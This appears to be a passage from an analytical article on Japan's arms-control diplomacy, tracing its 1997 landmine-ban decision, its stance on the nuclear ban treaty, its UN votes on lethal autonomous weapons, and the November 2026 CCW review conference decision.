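In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write one outside the convention, and they finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. The United States wanted exceptions, especially for the mines that defended South Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Japan had also hesitated, but Keizo Obuchi, who became foreign minister that September, ordered a policy review, arguing that it made no sense to help Cambodia clear its mines while opposing a ban on them. He signed the treaty in Ottawa in December. Japan ratified it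 in 1998, when Obuchi was prime minister, and had destroyed its stockpile of about a million mines by 2003. The government held that American forces could keep their own mines at bases in Japan, so joining did not require a dispute with the United States.

Japan joined the landmine ban even though the United States rejected it, so Washington's opposition does not always keep Tokyo out of a treaty. China and Russia also stayed out, yet Japan still promotes the ban, which weakens the claim that rules are only worth having if the major powers accept them. Japan presided over the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025. In *Statement delivered by Mr. ISHIKAWA Wataru*, Ishikawa (2025), the head of MoFA's conventional arms division, described wider membership as one of Japan's priorities and welcomed the Marshall Islands and Tonga. These efforts suggest that the government considers such treaties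 effective.

Still, Wareham was asking Japan to do more than it did in 1997, when Obuchi signed a finished landmine treaty that Japan had been late to support. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so Japan would have to help start one, perhaps outside the CCW.

The weapons also differ. Japan could do without landmines, which were cheap and old, but it expects autonomy to make up for a shortage of people. The security argument has grown stronger even for landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, while Japan was trying to widen its membership.

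The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less convenient precedent for campaigners. Japan has not joined it, despite Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. This suggests that Tokyo's willingness to break with Washington over a weapon depends on whether it thinks it needs that weapon. Campaigners therefore have to persuade the government that Japan can do without the weapons they want to prohibit, as it can without landmines.

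### Japan's votes at the General Assembly

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, votes on LAWS every autumn. On 29 October 2026 it voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move towards negotiating an instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number in favour. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

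Japan was not among the five, and it probably voted yes, as it had in 2023. The delegation's summary lists the G7, which includes Japan, among the 152 states that supported the first resolution in the full Assembly. Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the earlier committee vote that year as 164 to 5 with 8 abstentions, and Japan did not vote against the resolution then either.

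Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 UN resolution. In 2025 the committee's vote was 156 to 5, and the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Japan was not among the 21 original sponsors of the 2025 draft. These totals do not show how Japan voted in 2024, 2025 or 2026, except that it did not vote against the resolution in 2024 or 2026.

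A yes vote would commit Japan to very little, since resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The 2023 resolution asked for a report. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Even the 2026 resolution used the word "instrument", which covers a political declaration as well as a treaty. If negotiations did produce a treaty, Japan could still decline to ratify it.

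At least 33 of the 163 governments that voted yes in October use this freedom, as they are not on Automated Decision Research's list of the 130 that favour a legally binding instrument. The clearest case is the United States, which was among the supporters in 2023 as a G7 member and voted no three years later.

Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also changed its position on a separate resolution about military AI, supporting it in 2024 and opposing it in 2025. Japan did not join its ally in voting no on LAWS in 2026. This is only a modest sign of independence, because Japan could have avoided a no vote simply by abstaining.

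### The review conference in November 2026

Three weeks later, the CCW review conference took up the same question in Geneva. It opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th, but talks ran through the night until early Saturday the 21st. The Belga agency reported in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, while the United States and Russia were opposed.

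The United States had argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a proposal to negotiate a protocol by a fixed date. They wanted governments to settle the remaining issues in negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. 日本時事新聞 compared these proposals with the final decision:

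| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

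The GGE must now write the instrument itself, not just its elements, which is some progress. But the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol, and that recommendation also requires consensus.

Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Human Rights Watch was disappointed. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity. Activists blamed the military powers, particularly Russia and the United States, according to the AP report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026).

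Japan took part in the conference, but 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what Japan said there. The result is close to what Ichikawa had requested in September, when she hoped the conference would let the GGE build on what it had achieved. The news site sympathised with the government's caution but noted that Japan had set out its view before the GGE agreed on its text and before the United States proposed a non-binding document. It urged the government to tell the public, before the GGE meets again on 1 March 2027, whether it still holds that view.
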